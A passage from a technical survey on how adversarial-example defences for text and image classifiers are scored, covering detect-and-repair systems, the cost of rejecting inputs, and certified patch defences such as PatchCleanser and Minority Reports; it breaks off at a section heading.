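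| Repaired accuracy (RPA) | Right label after the defence acts | The attacked dataset |

The datasets are AGNews (news in four categories), Yahoo! (ten categories), and SST2 and Amazon (positive or negative opinions). These are the results under BAE, the attack that RAPID's detector finds hardest of the three:

| Dataset | NTA | ATA | DTA | DFA | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 94.3% | 74.8% | 57.6% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
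| Yahoo! | 76.5% | 27.5% | 82.5% | 96.3% | 73.1% |
| SST2 | 91.7% | 35.2% | 79.0% | 99.3% | 89.8% |
| Amazon | 94.2% | 44.0% | 80.6% | 99.99% | 93.9% |

Under the other two attacks, detection ranges from 87% to 97% and DFA from 92% to almost 100%. DFA is highest on the two two-label datasets, where repair is easiest.

With RPA, as with PSR, a defence gets credit for attacks that would have failed without it. On AGNews, BAE fools the classifier on only about one text in five, so accuracy on the attacked dataset is 74.8% with no defence. RPA is still useful for comparing defences against the same attack on the same dataset. On Amazon under BAE, for example, the best of the four rival defences reaches 75.2%, compared with 93.9% for RAPID.

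DFA is the larger problem. Yang and Li write that RAPID repairs 92% to 99% of "correctly identified adversaries", which makes DFA a share of detected attacks. On AGNews under BAE, RAPID would then repair 96.3% of the 57.6% of successful attacks it detects, or 55% of all successful attacks. That is inconsistent with the reported RPA of 93.6%. The attack succeeds on about 19.5% of texts, the difference between NTA and ATA. If the detector misses 42% of those, about 8% of all texts keep a wrong label, so RPA could not exceed 92%.

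Yang and Li's formula instead divides by all successful attacks. This fits the RPA almost exactly, since 74.8% plus 96.3% of 19.5% is 93.6%. But then RAPID gives the right answer to at least 39% of successful attacks without detecting them, even though each of those attacks fooled the classifier by definition. Perhaps they ran the repair step on every successful attack, detected or not. In that case, DFA measures how well repair works when detection is perfect, and RPA is higher than the full system would achieve.

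The choice matters even more when detection is weak. Against CLARE, an attack the detector was not trained on, DTA on SST2 is 62.5% and DFA is 59.4%, so RAPID repairs either 59% or 37% of successful attacks, depending on the reading. Counts of detected, repaired and missed attacks would show which figure is correct.

Yang and Li also tried an adaptive attack borrowed from image research, which lowered RPA by about 3 to 7 points in most cases. However, they report an RPA of 87.6% for one of these tests on Yahoo!, where the classifier is only 76.5% accurate on clean texts, so at least some of these figures look unreliable.

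### Attractors: a low attack success rate and few right answers

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, define their denominators more clearly. Their defence for image classifiers misdirects attacks that search step by step for a harmful change. It uses a watermark decoder, which looks for faint hidden patterns in an image, one for each class, and adds the decoder's output to the classifier's class scores. The decoder has little effect on the label of an ordinary image, but its output is very sensitive to small changes in the image, so an attack searching for changes that raise the score for "dog" tends to write the "dog" pattern into the image.

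The detector flags an image if its pattern scores are unusually high, low or spread out. A recovery step then chooses a label. If the attack seems to have targeted a particular class, this step returns the original classifier's answer without the decoder. If the attack seems only to have pushed the image away from its true class, it returns the class with the weakest pattern, which the attack probably suppressed.

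Let $A$ be the set of attacked images that fool the model, $B$ those that the detector also catches, and $C$ those in $B$ for which the recovery step finds the right label. Zhang and colleagues report

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{|B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recovery rate} = \frac{|C|}{|B|}.$$

They also report an "overall attack success rate", which is the undetected rate. They get it by multiplying the attack success rate by the miss rate. This calculation is exact here because the detection rate covers only successful attacks.

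Two attacks on CIFAR-10 show that the overall rate is a poor measure of repair. One is labelled OM in the paper, and the other, JSMA, changes a few pixels drastically. Both fool the model on every image before the detector acts. The last two columns are calculated from the detection and recovery rates.

| Attack | Detection rate | Recovery rate | Overall attack success | Repaired, of all attacks | Detected, wrong label |
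|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OM | 81.9% | 93.8% | 18.1% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| JSMA | 92.9% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 10.1% | 82.8% |

The defence does better against JSMA than against OM when measured by overall attack success. But it recovers the right label for only 10.9% of JSMA images, compared with three-quarters of OM images, and guessing among ten classes would do about as well as 10.9%. This matters little to an operator who discards flagged images, but one who uses the recovered labels would get a wrong answer for about 90% of JSMA images.

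These attackers ignored the detector and the recovery step. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacks use the recovered labels, overall success rose to 22.7% for OM and 16.1% for JSMA. They also concede that an attacker who removed the attractors would face a nearly undefended classifier. To prevent this, they trained a version that merges the decoder and the classifier into one network, but one of their own custom attacks succeeded against it 46.2% of the time.

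### When the system repairs a benign input

When a detect-first repair system flags a benign input by mistake, it changes the input or the label and answers anyway. As with the median filter that Wei and colleagues tried, this can turn a right answer into a wrong one (B1 to B4) without raising the refusal rate, and the user may never learn that anything went wrong.

RAPID is likely to cause this harm when its detector flags a benign text, because the repair step tries to move the model away from its current label, which is usually right for benign text. On a dataset with two labels, every "successful" repair of a correctly classified benign text produces a wrong answer.

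Yang and Li report a false-positive rate of about 2% on natural texts and say it causes very little loss of performance, but they don't report accuracy on clean text with the repair step switched on. Their NTA figures for RAPID match those of a classifier trained without any defence. In a separate test, the jointly trained model's accuracy is within half a point of the undefended classifier's, but this test also leaves out repair. RPA does include some untouched texts that went through the whole system, mixed with the repaired attacks.

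On Amazon, RAPID would flag roughly 20 of every 1,000 benign reviews, and the classifier would have labelled about 19 of those correctly. If the repair step flipped all 20 labels, the system would lose 19 right answers and gain one, so accuracy on benign reviews would fall by about 1.8 points. That loss is modest if attacks are common, but if only one input in a thousand is an attack, RAPID would rewrite about 20 benign reviews for every attack.

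The 2% may also be too low for other kinds of text. According to Yang and Li, the detector picks up signs such as grammar errors and misused words, which also occur in ordinary writing. The choice of benign inputs can greatly affect a detector's results. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests an image detector that works much like feature squeezing. It separates attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.997, but the area falls to 0.530, barely better than chance, when the benign inputs are ordinary photographs compressed as JPEG files.

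Zhang and colleagues measured 89.6% accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images with detection and recovery switched on, compared with 90.0% for the same model without them. But they set the detector to flag 0.5% of benign images for this test, while the detection and recovery rates in the table come from a setting that flags 5%. At 0.5%, the detector flags about 50 of the 10,000 test images and the system loses about 40 right answers, so about four in five false alarms seem to produce an error. If the same held at 5%, accuracy would fall to about 86%. The 0.5% setting looks like the better choice, since it still detects 81.1% of OM attacks and 90.1% of JSMA attacks, but Zhang and colleagues don't give recovery rates for it.

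Newer work on repair sometimes directly reports the loss of accuracy on benign inputs. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests an image-cleaning method at several strengths. From the weakest setting to the strongest, accuracy under attack rises from 48.2% to 69.1%, while accuracy on clean images falls from 91.2% to 85.7%. The strongest setting therefore gives more right answers overall than the weakest only if more than about one input in five is adversarial. This is a good reason to put a detector first, because most benign inputs then skip the cleaning.

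Repairing text can also change what its writer meant. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to find and remove adversarial changes. In one example, it treats the spelling "gurl" as a deliberate attempt to get past a child-safety filter. In another, it identifies an adversarial word that made a positive statement negative. Both may be sensible repairs of attacked text, but ordinary people also write "gurl", and a reviewer may have meant the negative word. *ExplainableGuard* reports that the cleaned texts stay very similar to the originals, but this is little protection against such harm, because deleting one word can reverse an opinion while leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

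Repair can make an attack work, as happened with the grey image and feature squeezing. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tests systems that clean a recording before checking whose voice it is. Adaptive attacks against one cleaning method raised the equal error rate (the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) to 53.3%. When the verifier received the same recordings without cleaning, the rate was 1.2%. The paper also tests a detector that compares the scores with and without cleaning. It might well catch these attacks, but a system that then returned the cleaned recording's result would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

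## Whether a rejection should count as a success

Repair can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so some operators may prefer a defence that flags attacked inputs without repairing them. Of the scores described so far, MagNet's rule counts a flagged attack as a full success, while PSR gives it no credit. Later work is more precise about when a rejection should count as a success, and the main dispute is over attacked inputs that have hardly changed.

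### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, scores a defence on one original image at a time. The defence $f$ succeeds on an image $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ itself correctly and, for every altered version $\hat{x}$ within a distance $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects. The share of images on which it fails is the robust risk with detection:

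$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right].$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two images and $\bot$ is a rejection. Subtracting the risk from 1 gives the robust accuracy with detection.

MagNet's score averages over the attacks tested. The maximum in this formula covers every change up to $\epsilon$, so the defence fails on an image if even one altered version produces a wrong answer without being rejected. No experiment can try every change, so a measured risk and an undetected rate are both only lower bounds.

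A defence that rejects everything never gives a wrong answer, so its risk would be zero without the condition $f(x) \ne y$. The condition raises its risk to 100%, because rejecting the untouched original counts as a failure and the defence does this on every image.

The condition also makes the risk depend on how the failures in the two rows of the worked example overlap. Suppose that the 1,000 adversarial inputs are altered copies of the 1,000 benign ones, and that no other change within $\epsilon$ would do more damage. The system fails to give the right answer for 145 of the originals and gives a wrong answer for 100 of the altered copies. The risk is 14.5% if all 100 of those copies come from the 145 failed originals, and 24.5% if none do. The separate scores, 85.5% on benign inputs and 90% under attack, aren't enough to calculate the risk because they don't show how many failures overlap.

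A defence could still get a perfect score by answering every untouched image and rejecting everything near it. However, Tramèr proves that anyone who could do this would also have most of what they need to repair attacks.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Take a defence that is robust with detection up to $\epsilon = 8/255$ per pixel. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that always answers, and that is robust to attacks of half the size. Given an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have changed by up to 4/255, the new classifier works as follows:

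1. Run the defence on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the defence accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the defence succeeds on the original image $x$ in the sense defined above. Then the search always finds an image that the defence accepts, because $x$ is itself within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ and the clean-input condition guarantees that the defence accepts it. The label the search returns is also correct. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 from $\hat{x}$, and therefore at most 8/255 from $x$, and within that distance the defence never accepts a wrong label.

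Tramèr points out that the same thing happens in error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect two flipped bits, since 011 isn't valid, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. In general, a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could use this classifier in practice because the search would take too long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of up to 4/255 allows about nine settings for each, so the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be much faster, but the guarantee would no longer hold because the search could miss the acceptable image.

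Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. This also needs an exhaustive search, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. A classifier that withstands attacks of 4/255 on 79% of images would give a detector that withstands attacks of 8/255 on at least 79%, but the detector might reject or mislabel the other 21% even without an attack.

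Together, the two results imply that a score of 90% for "repaired or rejected" at 8/255 is about as hard to achieve as a score of 90% for "repaired" at 4/255, if computing time is unlimited. Comparing the two scores at the same $\epsilon$ therefore makes the defence that may reject look better than it is.

### What fourteen detectors claimed

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Some papers report false-positive and miss rates rather than a robust risk, so for those he used the bound

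$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean images}.$$

The bound is pessimistic because it can count one image twice. Even so, 12 of the 14 claims implied a classifier more robust than any that researchers had built. The table lists five of the 14 claims, including several about detectors from earlier comparisons.

| Detector | Dataset | Largest change | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half that change |
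|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 overall | at least 99% | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 overall | at least 75% | 30% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 per pixel | at least 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 overall | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

One MNIST claim could not have been true in the worst case. It covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, and an attacker allowed changes that large can turn one digit into another.

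Tramèr argues that the designers of the other detectors had either made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing or reported a wrong figure. He thinks the second is much more likely, though he doesn't say it must be the case. Such errors usually occur because the designers tested only fixed attacks. He reads their results as estimates of the worst case, which is stricter than some of them may have intended. His argument doesn't refute designers who claimed only to catch the attacks they tried, but an operator could learn little about the next attack from their results.

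The construction's inefficiency leaves a gap in the argument. A classifier with unlimited time to answer may be much easier to build than a practical one, so it would be no surprise if a detector implied one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use more computing time to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but falls short on new ones, which suggests that the obstacle is a lack of data. His construction needs no more data than the original detector.

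The test can expose an implausible claim, but passing it doesn't confirm that a claim is correct. Roth and colleagues' detector is one of the two that pass, yet Tramèr and colleagues later cut its detection rate to zero. The test also needs a distance measure in which two steps of size $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$, and the usual way of measuring an adversarial patch doesn't meet this requirement.

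The evidence is strongest where the scores rest on proofs. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of 4/255, and a separately developed detector has a proven robust accuracy with detection of 37% at 8/255. When both distances are doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. The detector therefore roughly matches the classifier at twice the distance, which is very close to the predicted factor of two. Tramèr warns, however, that the argument about computing time is weaker here, because extra time certainly helps to prove robustness.

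Pang and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their rejector estimates how much probability the classifier gives to the true label, and they argue that learning this to a modest accuracy may be easier than learning to classify robustly. For an allowed error set by $\xi$, they liken the task to classification with at most $2/\xi$ classes. With $\xi = 0.1$ that means 20 classes, and they expect the rejector to be accurate enough on 70% to 90% of CIFAR test images. With $\xi = 0.5$ it means only four, but their guarantee covers only inputs on which the classifier's confidence is above $1/(2-\xi)$, so the easier task protects fewer inputs. For a rejector that has to stay accurate on every altered version of an image, they estimate the success rate from that of certified classifiers, so the estimate again depends on robust classification.

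The new rejector's measured gain is small. Under an attack of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on accepted images was 58.2% with the new rejector, compared with 57.3% when an adversarially trained classifier rejected images based on its own confidence.

A more recent system, described in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), explicitly uses a robust classifier as its detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the deployed classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to correctly label images that fool the first. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. They attacked both networks at once, with the system set to reject about 5% of clean images. Across three datasets, between 51% and 58% of the successful attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel got past the verifier.

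Under Tramèr's bound, their CIFAR-10 figures give a robust accuracy with detection of about 30% at 8/255. The best classifier in his comparison reaches 79% at 4/255, so the result is believable, if unexciting. The result also depends on the kind of attack: when the attacker limited the overall distance instead of the change per pixel, 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 went undetected.

### The case for free rejection

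Tramèr's definition counts a rejection as a success, and his theorem shows how hard that success is to achieve, but neither settles whether a rejection should count. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) argue in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* that it should. In their system, a classifier picks a class, and a detector for that class decides whether the image looks like a natural member of it. They hold that the system has properly handled any perturbed inputs it rejects, "regardless of whether they are misclassified". Their error on altered images is therefore the undetected rate, and flags in A2 do not add to it.

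Yin and colleagues count rejections of natural images against the system, since an answer on a natural image is accurate only if it is right and the system accepts it. They plot this accuracy against the error on altered images as the threshold moves, so a reader can see how much accuracy on natural images is lost when the error is lowered. When both measures are reported, counting the rejection of an altered image as a success is reasonable for a system whose job is to spot tampering, because the system has correctly flagged an image that was tampered with.

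A later version of the same work, called GAT, is one of Tramèr's 14 detectors. Its claimed robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 is at least 90% at an overall distance of 1.7, while the best classifier at half that distance reached 66%. Even if free rejection is a fair rule, the scores achieved under it may not be credible.

The rule's premise is still common. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) suggests adding its detector to adversarially trained classifiers to improve robustness "at the system level". This is an improvement only if a rejected attack counts as a success for the system. Operators can, however, adjust the detector's sensitivity to suit the application.

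The weak point in counting a rejection as a success is the assumption that an altered image must come from an attacker. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, give slight dirt on a camera as another possible cause. They tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which teaches a classifier to give low confidence to attacked images so that a threshold can reject them. On CIFAR-10, CCAT rejected 78.6% of images with random noise of only 1/255 per pixel. An ordinary classifier labelled 92.4% of such images correctly.

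### Charging for a rejection by the size of the change

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness on MNIST. At a limit of 0.4 per pixel, CCAT rejects 1.82% of clean images and has a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, but for 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less makes it reject. They argue that the system should have classified those inputs correctly, so rejecting them should count as an error. Larger changes make the right answer harder to find, so rejections there should carry a smaller penalty.

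They express this with a rejection loss $\ell(r)$, the charge for rejecting an image that the attacker has changed by a distance $r$. It never increases as $r$ grows. They use two versions:

$$\text{step: } \ \ell(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le \alpha_0 \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{ramp: } \ \ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^{t}.$$

The step loss treats a rejection as being as bad as a wrong answer for perturbations up to a set fraction $\alpha_0$ of the limit, and assigns it no loss for larger ones. With the ramp loss, the loss for a rejection falls gradually as the perturbation grows and reaches zero at the limit. A higher $t$ makes it fall faster.

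The total robust loss then lets the attacker choose whichever change does most harm:

$$L_\epsilon(f; \ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x') \le \epsilon} c(x')\right], \qquad c(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x') = y \\ \ell(d(x,x')) & \text{if } f(x') = \bot \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An evaluator may not know what a rejection will cost in service. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve from which anyone can work out the loss for their own charge. For each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the curve of robust error is

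$$s(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x') \le \alpha\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \ne y\} \ \vee \ \max_{d(x,x'') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right],$$

where $\vee$ takes the larger of the two terms. In words, the defence must answer correctly after any change up to $\alpha\epsilon$, and between there and $\epsilon$ it may either answer correctly or reject. At $\alpha = 0$, only rejecting the untouched image is an error, and the curve gives Tramèr's robust risk with detection. At $\alpha = 1$, every rejection is an error, and it gives the ordinary robust error of a classifier that must always answer. The curve for a classifier without a reject option is flat.

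For the step loss, the total robust loss is simply the height of the curve at $\alpha_0$. For the ramp loss, it is a weighted average of the whole curve:

$$L_\epsilon = \int_0^1 t(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\, s(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

The curve also shows what becomes of Tramèr's factor of two when small rejections stop being free. For problems with two classes, Chen and colleagues start from a classifier that always answers and make it reject every input within $\delta\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. The new system's error at $\alpha$ is then no higher than the old classifier's robust error at a distance of

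$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\epsilon, \ (1 - \delta)\epsilon\}.$$

This distance is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\epsilon' = (1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. If rejection counts as an error only on clean inputs ($\alpha = 0$), $\epsilon'$ is half of $\epsilon$, as in Tramèr's theorem. If the system must also answer inputs changed by up to half the limit ($\alpha = 1/2$), $\epsilon'$ is three-quarters of $\epsilon$. At $\alpha = 1$, $\epsilon'$ equals $\epsilon$, so the option to reject gives no benefit.

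### Two defences that change places

An invented example shows how much can depend on the penalty for a rejection. An attacker can make the first defence give a wrong answer on 20 images in 100. On another 50, the attacker can make it reject the image, but only with a change at least a quarter of the maximum allowed size. The second defence never rejects, and an attacker can make it give a wrong answer on 40 images in 100.

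Under the ramp loss, the attacker does the most harm on the 50 images by using the smallest change that forces a rejection, because that rejection carries the highest penalty. With $t = 2$, the penalty is $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, so the cautious defence's loss is $0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.5625 \approx 0.48$.

| Charge for rejecting | Cautious defence | Defence that never rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only (step, $\alpha_0 = 0$) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
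| Ramp, $t = 4$ | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Ramp, $t = 2$ | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Step, $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The cautious defence wins the first two rows and loses the others, although neither defence has changed.

Chen and colleagues' results include a real case, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which is a practical version of Tramèr's second construction. CPR looks for a nearby image that the classifier labels differently and rejects the input if it finds one. To keep this fast, it searches with 10 or 20 steps of PGD instead of trying every image, and on CIFAR-10 it looks only about 1.4/255 away. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, CPR on top of an adversarially trained classifier has a total loss of 0.039 when only rejections of clean inputs are penalised. The best rival, which rejects by confidence, has 0.060. With the ramp loss, CPR is only slightly better at $t = 4$, with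 0.059 against 0.065, and is worse at $t = 2$, with 0.133 against 0.075.

Their main experiment covers three datasets, with attacks at the limit used in training and at a higher one. They set every defence's threshold to reject 1% of clean, correctly classified validation images on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets, and attacked each defence with a set of adaptive attacks. The table compares the better of two versions of CPR with the best of five rivals.

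| Dataset and limit | CPR, clean rejections only | Best rival | CPR, ramp with $t = 2$ | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.075 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.096 | 0.245 | 0.187 | 0.955 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.380 | 0.471 | 0.390 | 0.475 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.849 |

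CPR has the lowest loss everywhere except in the first row under the ramp loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its loss barely depends on how rejections are penalised, but CCAT's rises from 0.723 to 1.000 once rejecting changes of up to a twentieth of the limit counts as an error. CPR's scores also pass Tramèr's test, since a loss of 0.429 means a robust accuracy with detection of 57% at 8/255, well below the 79% that classifiers reach at 4/255.

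The experiment's penalties for rejection rather favour CPR, though. The step losses penalise rejections only for changes up to a tenth of the limit, and the ramp losses give little penalty for rejecting changes close to the limit. In a separate test of the attacks on MNIST, the version of CPR that scores 0.039 has an error of at least 88% at $\alpha = 1$, where every rejection counts as an error. An attacker who only wants to stop it from answering can therefore do so for most images.

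### What a rejection costs

The size of the change is a good guide to whether the system could have answered, but not to how much harm a rejection does. A person can read a road sign as easily after a change of 8/255 as after 1/255, and a car that fails to read it has the same problem either way. Chen and colleagues' loss measures how excusable a rejection is, which helps a designer see where the defence starts rejecting too early but is less useful to an operator. Chen and colleagues accept that other losses could depend on the input as well as on the size of the change.

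Their MNIST figure for CCAT means that almost every image has some tiny change that causes a rejection. An attacker could search for that change, but a speck of dirt would be unlikely to produce it. The random-noise test by Addepalli and colleagues is better evidence of harm to ordinary users.

Addepalli and colleagues count outcomes separately, so they don't have to decide how much a rejection should count against a defence. For CIFAR-10 images under six attacks at 8/255, they report the share that the defence accepts and labels correctly under every attack, the share for which it accepts a wrong label under at least one attack, and the share it rejects under at least one attack. An image can be in both of the last two groups. Their own defence, FLSS, adds random noise to the network's internal features 100 times and rejects the image if too few of the resulting labels agree. They also test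 AWP, a form of adversarial training, with a confidence threshold.

| Defence | Always answered correctly | Wrong answer accepted at least once | Rejected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 44.1% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| FLSS | 43.2% | 33.7% | 47.4% |
| CCAT | 0% | 8.5% | 100% |

CCAT has by far the lowest rate of wrong answers of the three, but it doesn't answer any image reliably. Its 8.5% is probably too low. Addepalli and colleagues note that an adaptive attack with smaller changes, of 3/255, gets 36.5% of its images accepted, and CCAT scored much worse under Chen and colleagues' stronger attacks.

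For their main comparison, however, Addepalli and colleagues divide the first column by the sum of the first two. This gives 56.2% for FLSS and 53.0% for AWP, which they present as an improvement in robust accuracy. In the first column, FLSS has slightly fewer reliable right answers than AWP. Its advantage comes from rejecting images that AWP gets wrong, because the fraction leaves out rejected images. Many operators would want that trade, but the headline score again does not penalise rejection, even though they warn about a self-driving car abstaining at speed.

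An older approach, which *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces to Chow, gives every rejection the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for a rejection, a system that knows its chance of error should reject whenever that chance is above $c$. The same paper describes a stricter aim for inputs that an adversary chooses one after another, where the system must give no wrong answers and limit its number of rejections.

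A flat charge is easy to apply to results that other people have published. Take the three-copy ensemble and the detector with a threshold of 0.5 from the ImageNet comparison by Wei and colleagues. With their rates at face value, the share of attacks let through plus $c$ times the share flagged gives a loss per attack of

$$0.165 + 0.108c \quad \text{for the ensemble}, \qquad 0.034 + 0.966c \quad \text{for the detector}.$$

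The detector and the ensemble score equally when $c$ is about 0.15. On these figures, the detector is better for an operator who considers a rejected attack less than about 15% as bad as a wrong answer, and the ensemble is better for anyone else. This comparison excludes benign images, and the detector rejects far more of those than the ensemble does.

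## Certified patch defences: recovery and detection reported apart

Nearly all the rates so far were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could make them worse. Certified defences come with a proof that, for a given image, no attack of a stated kind can beat the defence, even if the attacker knows everything about it. Many of these proofs concern patch attacks, and papers on those usually say whether a defence repairs attacked images or only detects them.

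A patch attack changes one region of an image, such as the part of a road sign under a sticker. The attacker may put the region anywhere and fill it with any pixel values, but can't touch the rest. In symbols, the attacked image is

$$x' = r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot z,$$

where $x$ is the original, $r$ is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $z$ is whatever the attacker likes. A small region can be enough. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, made an MNIST classifier name a wrong digit of their choice on 45% of images by changing a 6-by-6 square, about 5% of each picture.

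### Two guarantees

Let $D$ be the defended system, $y$ the right label and $\bot$ an alert. For every patch up to the stated size, in every position,

- certified recovery guarantees that $D(x') = y$;
- certified detection guarantees that $D(x') = y$ or $D(x') = \bot$.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. In the notation of the eight outcomes, a recovery certificate means that every patched version of the image falls in A1. A detection certificate only rules out A4. Certified recovery therefore gives a lower bound on PSR, and certified detection gives one on the looser "repaired or flagged" figure. Neither gives a lower bound on TSR. A detection certificate also doesn't show how often the system will answer, and Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that an attacker can force a detector to raise an alert every time.

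An evaluator needs the true label to issue a certificate, so certificates cover labelled test images but not the images a system receives after deployment. A certified accuracy of 62% is an estimate for similar new images, and the operator can't tell which of them fall in that 62%. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

### Recovery with two masks

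PatchCleanser, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, covers parts of the image in the hope of covering the patch. Their main ImageNet test uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, about 2% of the area. By their formula, this calls for 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels, placed so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is. The system then works as follows:

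1. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label is in the minority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask copies keep the minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The evaluator certifies an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The system then can't return a wrong label for any patched version. Step 1 can't return one because the mask that hides the patch produces the correct label, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one. Step 2 can't return a wrong minority label because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. Step 3 can't return a wrong majority label because the copy with the hidden patch would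 then be in the minority, all its two-mask copies would be labelled correctly, and step 2 would already have returned its label.

PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% with a classifier that scores 84.8% undefended. It never raises an alert, so the only loss on benign images is the 0.9-point drop in clean accuracy. The certificate holds only for the stated patch. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image but 49.8% for any rectangle of up to that area.

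Certification is slow because the 36 masks make 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. *CertMask* (2025) claims higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier certified defences, using computation that grows only linearly with the number of masks.

### Detection with one

The Minority Reports defence also covers parts of the image, but it raises an alert when votes disagree. To protect MNIST digits from a 5-by-5 patch, it slides a 7-by-7 square over the image one pixel at a time and classifies all 484 covered copies. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it hides the patch completely at every position in some 3-by-3 block of neighbouring positions. Each 3-by-3 block votes for a class if its nine copies all get that label, and otherwise abstains. The system returns a class if all the votes are for it, and raises an alert if there are votes for two or more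 classes.

The attacker cannot influence the vote from the block that hides the patch. If that vote is for the true class, the system raises an alert when any other vote differs and gives the right answer when all the votes agree.

In the full version, a block votes when its average confidence in a class, leaving out the lowest of the nine scores, reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes more blocks abstain, which reduces false alerts. But McCoyd and colleagues certify an image only if every block votes for the right class, since an attacker could put the patch exactly where a block abstains. The threshold therefore trades one accuracy for the other. Three settings on CIFAR-10, again with a 5-by-5 patch, gave these results:

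| Clean accuracy | Certified detection |
|---|---|
| 78.8% | 77.6% |
| 90.6% | 62.1% |
| 92.4% | 43.8% |

Clean accuracy here counts only benign images that the system labels correctly without an alert. McCoyd and colleagues don't report false alerts separately, but their classifier labels 92.5% of images correctly when nothing is covered. The setting in the first row therefore loses at least 13.7 percentage points of correct answers, presumably mostly to alerts.

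### Why detection certifies more images

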